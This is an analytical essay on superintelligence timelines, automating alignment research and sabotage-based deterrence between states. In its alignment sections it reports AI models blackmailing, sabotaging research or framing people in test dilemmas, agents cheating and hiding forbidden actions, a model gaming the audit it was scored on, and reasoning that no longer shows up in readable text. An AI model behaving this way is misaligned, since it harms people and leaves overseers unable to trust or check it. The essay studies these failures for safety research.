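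The two endings share the same dates and the same two-month lead, so the choice between racing and slowing down does not follow from the timeline. But the slowdown ending is not evidence that slowing down would work, because Kokotajlo and his colleagues wrote it by asking what would be most likely to leave humans in control. They think slowing down is the better choice, but they do not endorse everything that happens afterwards in the story. The ending also gives some support to people who want a lead, because the United States gets good terms from China's AI by having more compute.

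In August 2027 OpenBrain's AIs speed up research 25-fold, so the company's two-month lead is worth about four years of ordinary progress, but people trying to work out whether the AI is safe still have only two months.

### How the forecast has moved

The AI Futures Project considered 2027 one of the most likely years for a superhuman coder to arrive, but some of its forecasters had later medians, including Eli Lifland, whose median was 2030. In July 2025 the group moved its median a year and a half later. By January 2026 it was forecasting superintelligence for 2034, according to the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*.

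Its timelines then shortened again. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was about 65 per cent as fast as the scenario had predicted, a figure they later raised to 75 per cent. In April, Kokotajlo moved his median forecast for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). An automated coder is an AI so useful that a leading company would rather dismiss all its human programmers than stop using AI for programming.

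In August, the group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explained a new method based on "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2, a gain of 1 over unaided work, and that the gain was doubling every five months. He thought an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of about 20, a gain of 19. Going from a gain of 1 to 19 would take a little over four doublings, or about 21 months, which points to spring 2028.

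Three months later that looked too slow. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as it had historically, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate that this puts the speed-up from AI five months ahead of the schedule in *AI 2027*. They now expect that, without a deliberate slowdown, developers will probably build an AI in 2027 that a company would choose over the world's best human researchers working without AI.

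METR's estimate is uncertain, since METR would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. If a government commits to a race because of one forecast, that forecast may change before the government finishes its data centres.

### Counting orders of magnitude

Aschenbrenner reached 2027 by a simpler method. In *Situational Awareness* he adds up the orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, by which the inputs to training grow. Compute for leading models had been growing by about half an order of magnitude a year, or roughly threefold, and algorithms had been improving at about the same rate. Together these add up to one order of magnitude a year, so effective compute should grow tenfold each year and 10,000-fold in four years.

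His forecast of a 100,000-fold rise therefore requires compute to grow faster than that trend. He supposes that training GPT-4 took three months, or about 130,000 minutes. With 100,000 times the effective compute, a laboratory could repeat the training in just over a minute. If growth only followed the trend, it would take 13 minutes.

This method measures the inputs to a model rather than its abilities. The AI Futures Project also uses effective compute, but its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* calls the idea that a single number for training compute determines ability "increasingly fraught".

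### How his technical forecasts stand

Nathan Delisle audited these inputs in June 2025 and found the predicted pace "roughly supported", with individual models as much as a factor of three above or below the trend. A two-year scorecard of Aschenbrenner's predictions cites the audit and adds evidence up to June 2026. Its author warns that AI probably wrote more than 30 per cent of the text. Claude also did most of the analysis for *How did Leopold do?* (2026), so the verdicts need checking against other evidence:

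| Forecast | Scorecard's verdict | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Compute and algorithms each improve about threefold a year | On track | The verdict relies on Delisle's audit, so it is current only to mid-2025. |
| Investment rises towards a trillion dollars | On track, and ahead of forecast | The capacity of AI chips has grown by more than 300 per cent a year since 2022, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. |
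| AI revenue reaches $100 billion a year by mid-2026 | Behind, but not graded | *How did Leopold do?* put the highest figure at $60 billion in March 2026. |
| Models surpass college graduates by 2025 or 2026 | On track | Several systems earned perfect scores at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, but Planned Obsolescence found no sign that AI could organise a wedding unaided. |
| Open-source models fall behind | Wrong | The best Chinese models trail by about four months on one index, though the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* suggests that the true gap is larger. |
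| AI does the work of an AI researcher by 2027 | Open | Anthropic has reported AI agents running a research project, and METR's later estimate suggests that AI is already speeding up research. |

The mistake about open-source models weakens the third step of the argument for racing. If anyone can download a nearly equal model a few months later, winning gives a lead of only those months, which is enough only if progress becomes very fast.

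Kannegieter's technical objections date from 2024. He argued that language models could not reason, would run short of good training data and could not stop inventing facts. He pointed out that GPT-4 got fewer than one in ten calculations right once the numbers had five digits. Planned Obsolescence reports that by August 2026 AI agents had settled more than a dozen open mathematical questions, and that formal proof checkers had confirmed the results. The claim that models cannot reason no longer holds, though unreliability still limits AI on long practical projects.

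### How much AI research AI already does

The most detailed public evidence comes from Anthropic, which studied its own staff. By May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the code added to Anthropic's codebase, up from a few per cent before February 2025. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly exaggerates the gain in productivity, because it measures quantity, not quality. In a March survey of 130 research staff, the median estimate was that people could produce four times as much with Anthropic's best model as without AI. The company thinks the true gain was somewhat smaller.

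Claude does best when someone else sets the goal. In one test, a model has to speed up code that trains a small AI system. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the code run four times as fast. On average, Claude Opus 4 made it run three times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it run 52 times as fast in April 2026.

In another experiment, Claude agents studied how a weak model could supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers spent about a week on the problem and closed 23 per cent of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best the strong model could do. The agents closed 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined work, for about $18,000. They designed every experiment, although people chose the problem and the scoring. The result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

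Claude is weaker at deciding what to do next. Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher had gone off course and asked models to suggest a better step. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how each session ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to what the researcher had done in 64 per cent of cases. In 127 cases where the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 per cent of the time.

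If people continue to choose research directions, they will limit how fast research can go. If they still did a tenth of the work at their old pace, research could go at most ten times as fast, however quickly AI did the rest. Anthropic has already found that people cannot review code as fast as Claude writes it. But it considers a general stall unlikely, and thinks AI might eventually learn to choose research directions too.

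These findings make a short timeline more plausible, but Anthropic did not conclude that the United States should race. It expects it would slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. Gordon Goldstein, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, objected that Anthropic had not even mentioned China and that a global pause would be impossible without it.

### If superintelligence takes longer

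A long timeline would give China time to catch up. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner argues that effective compute cannot keep growing at its current rate far into the 2030s. Companies can raise the cost of a data centre from millions of dollars to a trillion only once, and the gains from specialising chips for AI will run out. If AGI has not arrived by then, he thinks it may be a long way off. American companies could no longer pull ahead by spending far more each year, while China could keep building power stations and learning to make better chips.

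Someone who expects the US lead over China to shrink might want the United States to use it soon. But a lead of a year or two would be worth less if progress were slow, because rivals could see new weapons coming and respond. The United States might do better to offer China a bargain early, while America still had a technological advantage to give up. China would have less reason to accept, though, if it expected to be stronger later.

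More time would also help inspectors, because engineers could develop and test tamper-resistant monitoring devices. Kannegieter thought an extra decade would let governments build trust and researchers make progress on safety. But inspection would become harder as better algorithms reduced the compute a secret project needs. If algorithmic efficiency kept tripling every year, a developer who needs 59,000 chips today would need only one chip after ten years.

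How a delay affects verification therefore depends on what causes the delay. If AI proved difficult to develop, companies would go on improving their algorithms, and dangerous projects would become easier to hide. Under a halt like the one Scher and colleagues propose, restrictions on research would slow those improvements while inspectors gained experience.

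## Can AI systems do the alignment research in time?

How much alignment research people can finish before superintelligence arrives depends on how much of it AI can do for them, whether they have two years or ten. Automated alignment research means using AI systems to do the research needed to align their more capable successors. The case for using a lead as a safety margin relies on this automation, because the lead that Anthropic hopes the United States can secure by 2028 is only 12 to 24 months.

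Suppose people would need ten years to learn how to align a superintelligence, and AI works 20 times as fast on whatever part of the job it can do. If AI can do 99 per cent of the work, the job takes about seven months. At 90 per cent it takes about 17 months, which still fits within a two-year lead, but at 50 per cent it takes more than five years. Someone who expects AI to do only half the work has to conclude that no realistic lead is long enough, which is a strong reason to prefer a halt.

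AI also speeds up the research that makes models more capable. If alignment and capabilities research both go 20 times as fast, dangerous systems arrive in a twentieth of the time, and researchers get no more alignment work done before then. A lead over rivals helps because it lets a developer move chips from improving its models to aligning them.

### Aschenbrenner's plan

In *Superalignment*, Aschenbrenner argues that people cannot align a vastly superhuman system directly, because they would be like first graders supervising someone with a doctorate. But he expects the first systems able to automate AI research to be only somewhat superhuman, so supervising them would be more like a bright high-school student supervising that person. He wants people to align these systems, then have millions of copies work out how to align the next generation.

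He expects people to align the early systems by combining several imperfect methods. One relies on work being easier to judge than to produce. He needs months or years to write a paper, but only a couple of hours to tell whether someone else's is any good. AI assistants could make judging easier still by pointing a human reviewer to a suspicious line in a million lines of code. He doubts that they would help as much with ideas beyond the reviewer's understanding, such as quantum physics for someone who knows only Newtonian physics.

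Researchers could also look inside the model. Aschenbrenner thinks they may not be able to fully explain how a large model works, but he is hopeful about "lie detectors" that pick up the internal activity associated with lying. He also expects the first AGIs to do much of their reasoning in readable text.

Because these methods might fail, he wants other defences around the automated researchers. The researchers would run on computers with no outside connection, and a laboratory might spend as much compute on monitoring them as on running them. He says a true superintelligence could probably get around almost any such defence, so these measures would only give people more time. He calls the whole approach "muddling through" and concedes that, given the stakes, it is in some sense a terrible plan.

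### Weak-to-strong generalization

Aschenbrenner is especially hopeful about weak-to-strong generalization, which he helped to develop at OpenAI. This method supervises a model on problems people understand and relies on the good behaviour carrying over to problems they do not. Similar generalization already happens across languages, as models trained on ratings of English answers also tend to behave well in French. A superhuman model could presumably recognise when an action would break the law, and weak supervision might be enough to make it avoid such actions.

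Nobody could test this on superhuman models in 2023, so *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) used a small model in place of the human supervisor:

1. The researchers trained a small model, the "teacher", on correct answers to a task.
2. The teacher answered new questions, making some mistakes.
3. They trained a much larger model, the "student", on the teacher's answers.
4. They compared the student with an identical large model trained on correct answers.

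The result is the "performance gap recovered":

(student's score − teacher's score) ÷ (large model's score with correct answers − teacher's score)

If the teacher scores 60 per cent, the student scores 75 and the large model trained on correct answers scores 90, the student has recovered half of the 30-point gap between the teacher and the large model. A student that only copied its teacher would also score 60 per cent and recover none of the gap.

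Researchers trained GPT-4 on answers from a model at about the level of GPT-2, and it came close to the level of GPT-3.5 on language tasks. This required encouraging GPT-4 to trust its own confident answers when the weaker model disagreed. Models trained by weaker ones recovered much less of the gap between the weaker model's performance and their own full ability when predicting which chatbot answers people would prefer, a task closer to real alignment training.

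The experiment shows that a model can learn more than its supervisor knows, but it was easier than the real problem because GPT-4 had already read a great deal of text by people who could do the tasks. No one has written down how to do what only a superintelligence can do. A later theoretical paper, *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), finds that the main limits come from the teacher's quality and the training objective. A student that trains too long on a weak teacher's answers starts to learn the teacher's mistakes as well.

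### OpenAI's Superalignment team

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a team to carry out a plan like Aschenbrenner's, and he worked on that team. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike led it, and Leike described the plan in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023). The team would build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher, then use it to work out how to align superintelligence. The team had until mid-2027, and OpenAI promised it 20 per cent of the compute the company had already secured.

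Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team less than a year after forming it. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get compute and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune reported, citing people familiar with the team's requests, that OpenAI had never delivered the promised 20 per cent of compute. Leike moved to Anthropic to continue the same line of work.

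Even if OpenAI had kept the promise, the team's share would have shrunk, because the promise covered only compute secured by July 2023. If the company's compute then tripled each year, the promised compute would have been less than 1 per cent of the total by mid-2026.

OpenAI's broken promise shows how easily a laboratory can divert the resources that alignment research needs, even without an intelligence explosion under way, though it does not show that automating the research is impossible. Aschenbrenner thinks laboratories should be ready to give alignment a large fraction of their compute during the explosion, when each would be under most pressure to improve its models. A month after OpenAI dissolved the team, he wrote that no laboratory had shown much willingness to make large sacrifices for safety.

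### Checking research that people could not do

The most obvious objection is that AI might deliberately sabotage the research. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, writing for the UK AI Security Institute, argue in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) that the plan could fail even without sabotage. Much alignment research consists of "fuzzy" tasks, which have no clear standard of success. People's judgment on these tasks is unreliable, so they may approve work with serious mistakes. An honest AI could then produce a "compelling but catastrophically misleading" assessment, and developers would release a misaligned system that they believed was safe.

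For example, an automated researcher might design a test for deception and report that a new model passed. A human reviewer could check the code and repeat the experiment. The reviewer would find it much harder to judge whether the test would work on a model far more intelligent than any that existed when the AI designed it.

Mathematical results are easier to check than alignment research, since software can verify every step of a formal proof. AI's recent results in mathematics are therefore weaker evidence that it can do alignment research than they may seem. Success is also easier to measure in research on making models more capable. A reader of Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research* points out that revenue from AI eventually shows whether such research worked, while people have to judge alignment themselves and may get it wrong. Developers can also recover from a failed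 attempt to make a model more capable. If capabilities research is therefore easier to automate, automation could widen the gap between what AI can do and what people can control.

Mistakes could also pass from one generation of AI systems to the next. Aschenbrenner thinks an intelligence explosion could increase algorithmic efficiency 100,000-fold within a year, which amounts to five tenfold increases. He wants developers to be extremely confident in their alignment methods before each one. If each step had an independent 90 per cent chance of going well, all five would go well only 59 per cent of the time. With a 99 per cent chance at each step, all five would go well 95 per cent of the time.

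The steps may not be independent. A more capable generation might find its predecessor's mistakes, which would improve the odds. But if every generation relied on tests with the same blind spot, repeated success would give people false confidence.

Hendrycks and colleagues have a broader objection. They distinguish "tame" technical problems, which have clear boundaries and criteria for success, from "wicked" problems, which are open-ended and change as people try to solve them. Making current models follow instructions is a tame problem. No single discovery would settle the wicked problem of steering a rapidly evolving population of AIs during an intelligence recursion, because each fix may create new difficulties and people have to keep adapting their safeguards.

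Aschenbrenner doesn't expect a single solution either, but he disagrees about whether people and trusted AI systems could adapt fast enough. Using AI to adapt the safeguards would be faster, but people would then have to trust it with decisions they had no time to check.

### Carlsmith's conditions for safe automation

In an April 2025 talk at Anthropic (*Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment*), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith called safely automating alignment research "basically the key question for solving alignment". His longer essay, *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), concludes that people have a real chance of doing this but could fail in many ways.

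Carlsmith's intermediate goal is an AI that does alignment research as well as the best human experts. Such a system would not have to be a superintelligence, so people would have a better chance of checking its work. To use it safely, they would need to meet several conditions:

- They can tell good research from bad.
- The AI is not scheming, meaning that it is not secretly pursuing goals of its own, or they can get honest work from it anyway.
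- They have enough time, compute and staff, and actually devote them to alignment.

People can evaluate research by examining the finished work or the process that produced it. Someone who cannot follow an argument may still have good reason to trust it if the AI that produced it has been reliable on similar questions. Most people come to trust human experts in the same way, but a new kind of AI would have a much shorter record.

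Carlsmith would automate empirical research first. Experiments give results that others can repeat, but even human experts often disagree about conceptual research, such as an argument about how a superintelligence would reason. Empirical work might produce better ways to supervise AI and detect when it is lying, which people could then use to decide whether to trust it with conceptual questions.

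This order makes sense, but it takes time, and a government in a close race might skip the later checks. The argument by Bowkis and colleagues also applies to part of the empirical work, because someone has to judge what experiments on today's models imply about much more capable ones.

### Experiments with automated researchers

Anthropic has tested Claude on the weak-to-strong problem that OpenAI studied in 2023. In the April 2026 experiment described earlier, AI agents recovered almost all of the performance gap. The teacher model had half a billion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights) and the student had four billion, according to Anthropic's *Automated alignment researchers*. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 shared their findings on a forum, according to The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*. The article's headline also says that the gains vanished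 in production. The agents had found methods that suited the small models, which is useful but much less so than a general solution.

A larger study followed in August. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner chose ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, obeying disguised harmful requests, and sycophancy (agreeing with users when they are wrong). For each, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed a training method, tried it on a small open model for about 30 minutes and received a score on three to five tests.

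The score measured how far the method had moved the model from its original result towards a perfect one. Chen and colleagues combined the test scores with a geometric mean, so a method that brought no improvement on even a single test scored zero overall. They kept another test hidden from the agents. The agents' top method improved the result on that test for all ten behaviours, and the gains held on models up to 4.7 times as large.

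For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers spent up to eight hours each devising methods for seven of the behaviours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea for all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. An agent cost about $4 an hour and a researcher $150. Giving agents a human idea to start from did not improve their results.

The comparison favours the agents because the human researchers could not test and revise their ideas. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which would have scored well by luck. The check for side effects was weak too. The models' scores for following instructions fell in all ten cases, by about 10 to 12 points in five of them, but the samples were too small for these drops to disqualify a method.

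The most direct test of Aschenbrenner's plan came at the end of the study. Claude Sonnet 5 had to align an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had received some alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet tried more than 50 sets of training data. The best set contained only about 2,400 examples and raised the early version's score on an automated alignment audit to 65 per cent. The released version of Opus 4.8, which had been through Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72 per cent.

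This is good evidence that a model can do useful alignment work on a slightly stronger one. But on the capability index that Chen and colleagues used, the two models scored 156 and 158, a tiny gap compared with the one between a person and a superintelligence. Sonnet 5 was also trying to raise its score on the same audit that produced the final result, so the 65 per cent may exaggerate how well the training worked.

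People had already done some of the hardest work by deciding which behaviours to measure and checking that the tests were sound. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* calls measuring the success of alignment research "enormously challenging". Agents have nothing to optimise if nobody has noticed a problem or built a test for it. AI agents have also cheated and tried to hide forbidden actions, so developers cannot take their reports on trust.

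### Whether good behaviour carries over

A model that passes a test may still misbehave elsewhere. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, studied this with fictional dilemmas in which a model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22 per cent of cases. They trained versions of it on different material:

| Training material | Misbehaviour afterwards |
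|---|---|
| Examples of an AI behaving well in very similar dilemmas | 15 per cent |
| Similar examples in which the AI also explains its values | About 3 per cent |
| A larger set of examples with explanations (about 85 million tokens) | About 1 per cent |
| Advice to people who face ethical dilemmas of their own (3 million tokens) | About 1 per cent |

The advice worked as well as the larger set, though it had about a twenty-eighth of the text and looked much less like the test. The result depended heavily on the quality of the answers. In a final step, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. When Kutasov and colleagues left out that step, the rate was 19 per cent. In a separate experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent.

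Training directly on dilemmas like those in the test was less reliable. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 this way, and the model almost never chose blackmail, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. An automated researcher asked only to lower the rate of blackmail could have reported this training as a success. Similarly, when Chen and colleagues' agents optimised for a single test, the resulting methods did not generalise.

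*Teaching Claude Why* is encouraging because it shows that some alignment training carries over to very different situations, but researchers cannot yet count on this happening. Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, was less positive in December. Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

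Lindsey also reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning. Aschenbrenner hoped that readable reasoning would help people supervise the first AGIs, but such reasoning may become less useful before those systems arrive.

Some people who work on alignment are pleased with current models but doubt that the plan will work. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic wrote in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) that most current models were "pretty well aligned", but he was still very worried about future ones.

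### How quickly researchers could find out

Automated researchers make fast progress when experiments are short. In the August study, five agents could in principle complete 150 half-hour training runs in 15 hours. Chen and colleagues warn that more serious failures may appear only when an AI works on its own for days, and that researchers may need many long runs to see them. If each run took three days, 150 runs would take the five agents 90 days. More chips would allow more runs at once, but agents that learn from earlier runs would still have to wait for the results.

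A country with a lead of several months could therefore use up much of it on one search for a remedy. For this reason, Chen and colleagues see a risk that alignment will improve more slowly than capability. A developer could keep alignment from falling further behind by holding back more capable models until the alignment work caught up, but it could not tell from the length of its lead how long that would take.

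## Would mutual threats of sabotage prevent a race?

A country that leads in AI gains time to work on safety only if its rivals leave its project alone. Hendrycks and colleagues expect rivals to sabotage the leading project, and hope the prospect of sabotage will keep every state from seeking dominance through AI. Most of their critics agree that a bid for dominance could alarm other powers, but doubt that this alarm would lead to credible threats of sabotage, or that such threats would stop a race.

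### What deterrence needs

A state deters another by convincing it that some action would cost too much or would probably fail. David Abecassis, who helped to write the draft agreement on a halt, sets out seven conditions for this in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), where he writes for himself and not for the institute. They reduce to three broad requirements, and theorists of deterrence usually add a fourth, about assurance:

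1. Both sides know which action would bring a response.
2. Each side can tell when the other has taken that action.
3. The response is believable, and would cost the other side more than the action could gain.
4. A state that holds back is safer than one that goes ahead.

Nuclear deterrence meets these requirements fairly well. A missile attack is unmistakable, satellites and radar detect it within minutes, and enough weapons would survive to destroy the attacker. MAD also lets each side own nuclear weapons, whereas MAIM is meant to stop states from building superintelligent AI, so rivals have to respond before any harm occurs.

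Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, conclude that MAIM lacks most of the features that made MAD reliable. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that critics should not judge a strategy based on prevention by the standards of one based on retaliation. Hendrycks and Khoja are right about attribution. Wildeford and Delaney object that AI attacks might be hard to trace, but a government deciding whether to start a project will care mainly about whether it will be sabotaged, rather than who would do it.

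Mazarr argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that MAIM reverses the logic of the Cold War, when peace depended on neither side being able to gain by striking first. A president who received a doubtful warning of a nuclear attack could wait, because American submarines could still retaliate. Under MAIM, waiting might mean permanent defeat, so even a doubtful warning is a reason to attack.

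### Where the line would be

Hendrycks and Khoja would draw the clearest red line at an intelligence recursion. Critics reply that a state could approach it by "salami slicing", advancing in steps too small to justify a response. Claude already writes most of Anthropic's new code, and no government publicly treated any of the steps that led to this as a provocation.

Abecassis adds that a company might cross a line without meaning to. A model trained to be better at programming will probably also be better at AI research. Its developers cannot reliably predict its abilities, and giving it new tools after training can extend them.

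Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a threat can work even if nobody knows exactly what would trigger it. American generals have indicated that they might respond to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and no rival seems to want to test how destructive it would have to be. If talks failed to clarify the limits, a rival would learn from a minor act of sabotage that it had gone too far. Delaney makes a similar point about Russia, which does not know exactly what would lead a NATO country to shoot down one of its aircraft, but is still more cautious than it would be if NATO countries never shot any down.

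They have the stronger argument about vagueness. But both of their examples involve events that the two sides would notice, such as a power cut or an aircraft crossing a border. Outsiders cannot easily see how much of a company's research still depends on people.

Timing is a harder problem for MAIM. Abecassis thinks a recursion might produce superintelligence too quickly for anyone to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections have the process taking months to years. But even months could leave little time to respond. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain eventually makes a year's algorithmic progress every week, so an intelligence report that took six weeks to reach a president would be behind by six years' worth of progress.

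Abecassis would draw the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. Hendrycks and Khoja concede much of his point by accepting that governments may need earlier lines if a recursion proves too fast. An earlier line would be easier to monitor, but it would also forbid more of ordinary AI development.

### Whether rivals would see it crossed

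The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold considers observation the main weakness of MAIM. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), he warns that governments may watch chips, compute and data centres but miss better algorithms, new model designs and more efficient use of data. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised American officials in January 2025 because its developers had needed much less computing infrastructure than their American competitors. A similar but larger advance could bring a rival close to superintelligence without any unusual construction.

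Governments could also mistake a harmless project for a threat. In Arnold's example, China stockpiles advanced chips for a national cloud computing service, and the United States attacks because it thinks China is trying to build superintelligence.

Suppose one in 20 large AI projects is a recursion, and an intelligence agency recognises 90 per cent of recursions but also raises the alarm over 5 per cent of harmless projects. Out of 2,000 projects, it would identify 90 recursions, miss ten and wrongly accuse 95 harmless projects, so more than half of its alarms would be false.

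In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary on MAIM, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) fear that each side would watch the other with near-paranoia. They warn of "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility could lead to premature attacks, but say any race to superintelligence carries this danger. They think MAIM reduces it by encouraging states to talk, allow inspections and leave their projects open to observation.

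This is a reasonable defence of their proposals, but it does not show that the standoff would hold without them, and they would take time to adopt. Abecassis also points out that the plan is circular. The threat of sabotage is supposed to persuade rivals to allow inspections, but a state needs something like inspections to know when to carry out the threat.

Spying can partly make up for the lack of agreed inspections, because lax security at most laboratories lets governments learn a good deal about them. But Arnold thinks American laboratories are easier to infiltrate than Chinese ones, because China's authoritarian government can monitor people more closely. A spy who checks a project's progress can also steal its methods, so each side has a reason to expel the spies MAIM relies on.

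Wildeford and Delaney add that developers may learn to spread training across many sites or hide it underground. This is less urgent while training still requires vast data centres, but MAIM would have to lead to effective inspections before better algorithms made smaller, hidden projects possible.

### What sabotage could achieve

Stuxnet shows that sabotage can damage a programme without stopping it. Abecassis cites an estimate that the worm affected only about 11 per cent of the Iranian centrifuges it could have reached. Iran replaced damaged machines and went on enriching uranium. In June 2025, fifteen years after researchers discovered the worm, the United States and Israel escalated from cyberattack to bombing Iran's enrichment sites.

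An AI project might recover from sabotage faster than a uranium plant. Developers watch a model's performance closely during training and save copies, so they can return to an earlier one if something goes wrong. In war games that Abecassis has seen, the United States and China often sabotaged each other in secret, and both kept developing AI, but more slowly. He acknowledges that the sample is small.

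Mazarr writes that neither country could physically attack hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. An attacker may not need to hit that many, since a recursion would probably depend on a few of the largest data centres. But if those were destroyed, the victim would still know how to build a model and could move its work to the remaining data centres.

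Rehman and his co-authors also question why the threat of sabotage would make anyone stop. A state that gives up its project loses roughly what it would lose in an attack, so it might as well continue and hope the attack fails.

The strength of this objection depends on the stakes. Suppose success is worth *V*, the attempt costs *C*, and a state whose project is sabotaged also suffers a punishment *P*. If *s* is the chance that sabotage works and holding back is worth zero, the state should hold back when (1 − *s*)*V* − *C* − *sP* is below zero. Some invented values show how much *s* would have to be:

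| Value of success (*V*) | Cost of the attempt (*C*) | Added punishment (*P*) | Sabotage deters if its chance of working exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0 | 90 per cent |
| 10 | 1 | 5 | 60 per cent |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 50 per cent |

In the first row, the saboteur would have to be almost certain of success. Punishment lowers that threshold, but it requires attacking things other than the AI project, which increases the risk of war. Abecassis expects MAIM to drift toward punishment because sabotage alone would be too weak. In the last row, the state values superintelligence less, perhaps because it fears losing control of it. Deterrence therefore works best on governments that already take that danger seriously.

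Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even if it doesn't stop a determined state. Having to protect its project would still slow that state down and reveal its intentions, and the state might choose safer methods if rivals tied their threats to recursion. They add that they do not expect any state to persist against such a response in practice.

Delay could be valuable, since an extra year might let alignment researchers find a serious flaw. But the critics are right that Stuxnet is evidence only that sabotage can slow a race, not that it can prevent one. If both sides lost a year, the gap between them would be unchanged, so neither would have a longer lead to use for safety work.

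### Whether a nuclear power would act

A threat must also be believable. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the 2018 American Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. A Chinese leader who ordered an attack on American data centres would have to consider that possibility. The United States could strengthen its position by promising massive retaliation in advance. It might also dismiss a Chinese warning as a bluff.

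Hendrycks and Khoja regard the bid for dominance as aggression and sabotage as self-defence. They expect governments to accept this view as they learn what superintelligence could do, and argue that people in 1930 would have found mutual assured destruction equally absurd.

In the early 1960s American officials faced a similar choice over China's first atomic bomb. President Kennedy considered a nuclear-armed China a grave danger, and in 1963 an American envoy sounded out Nikita Khrushchev about stopping the programme. Khrushchev showed little interest. A State Department study the next year concluded that a Chinese bomb would not change the balance of power enough to justify the risks of an attack. It also warned that bombers might miss some installations, leaving China able to finish the weapon anyway.

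In September 1964 President Johnson's senior advisers decided they would rather let China test a bomb than start an unprovoked attack. American intelligence had found the test site, but in August it had predicted no test before the end of the year, because it thought China lacked enough nuclear material. China tested its bomb on October 16.

The United States held back even though it had thousands of nuclear weapons at the time and China had none. An attack on a nuclear-armed rival's AI project would be more dangerous. Hendrycks and Khoja could reply that Johnson's advisers thought they could live with a Chinese bomb, whereas nobody could live with a rival's superintelligence. This is a real difference, but it strengthens the case for deterrence only if leaders are confident of it before they have seen a superintelligence. The intelligence failure of 1964 happened even though satellites could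 photograph the test site, and an AI programme would offer fewer visible clues.

Governments have been more willing to attack weaker opponents. Hendrycks and Khoja use Iran as their parallel, but Iran could not retaliate with nuclear weapons when its enrichment sites were bombed. The record suggests that covert interference between the United States and China is likely, but that either government would hesitate to bomb the other's data centres. The critics have the stronger argument here as long as leaders remain unsure what superintelligence would do.

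### What a state would gain by holding back

Threats of sabotage must also come with a promise that states that comply will be safe. The calculation above assumed that a state lost nothing by holding back. If its rival then built superintelligence, holding back could be worth −5 instead of zero. A state whose project was sabotaged would also suffer this loss. In the last row of the table, the chance of successful sabotage needed for deterrence would rise from 50 to about 86 per cent.

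China could not expect the United States to stop if Chinese laboratories carried on. Delaney thinks that a China worried enough to sabotage American projects would probably accept limits on its own projects. It would be harder to secure an American promise not to overthrow the Chinese government, because nobody could enforce it once the United States had superintelligence. Delaney suggests training American models to refuse such orders and to block the creation of any model without the same restriction. China would have to trust that the training worked, which is an alignment problem in itself.

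Hendrycks and Khoja rely on mutual vulnerability instead of trust. If each side could see and disable the other's project, neither would have to believe the other's promises. This answers the objection for two powers with similar programmes but does little for weaker states. Hendrycks and Khoja admit that a country such as Russia might prefer outright war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals or stealing their models.

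Another limit of deterrence is that it works on governments, while companies make many of the decisions about AI. In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Gibbons (2026) finds that the comparison with nuclear weapons has prevailed over at least fifty other analogies for AI. She considers it useful as a warning about concentrated responsibility. An American president has sole authority to launch nuclear weapons, and the head of an AI company can similarly make a decision that endangers millions. But a company harms people indirectly, when others misuse the model it has released, and nuclear strategy has no equivalent to releasing a powerful technology to the public.

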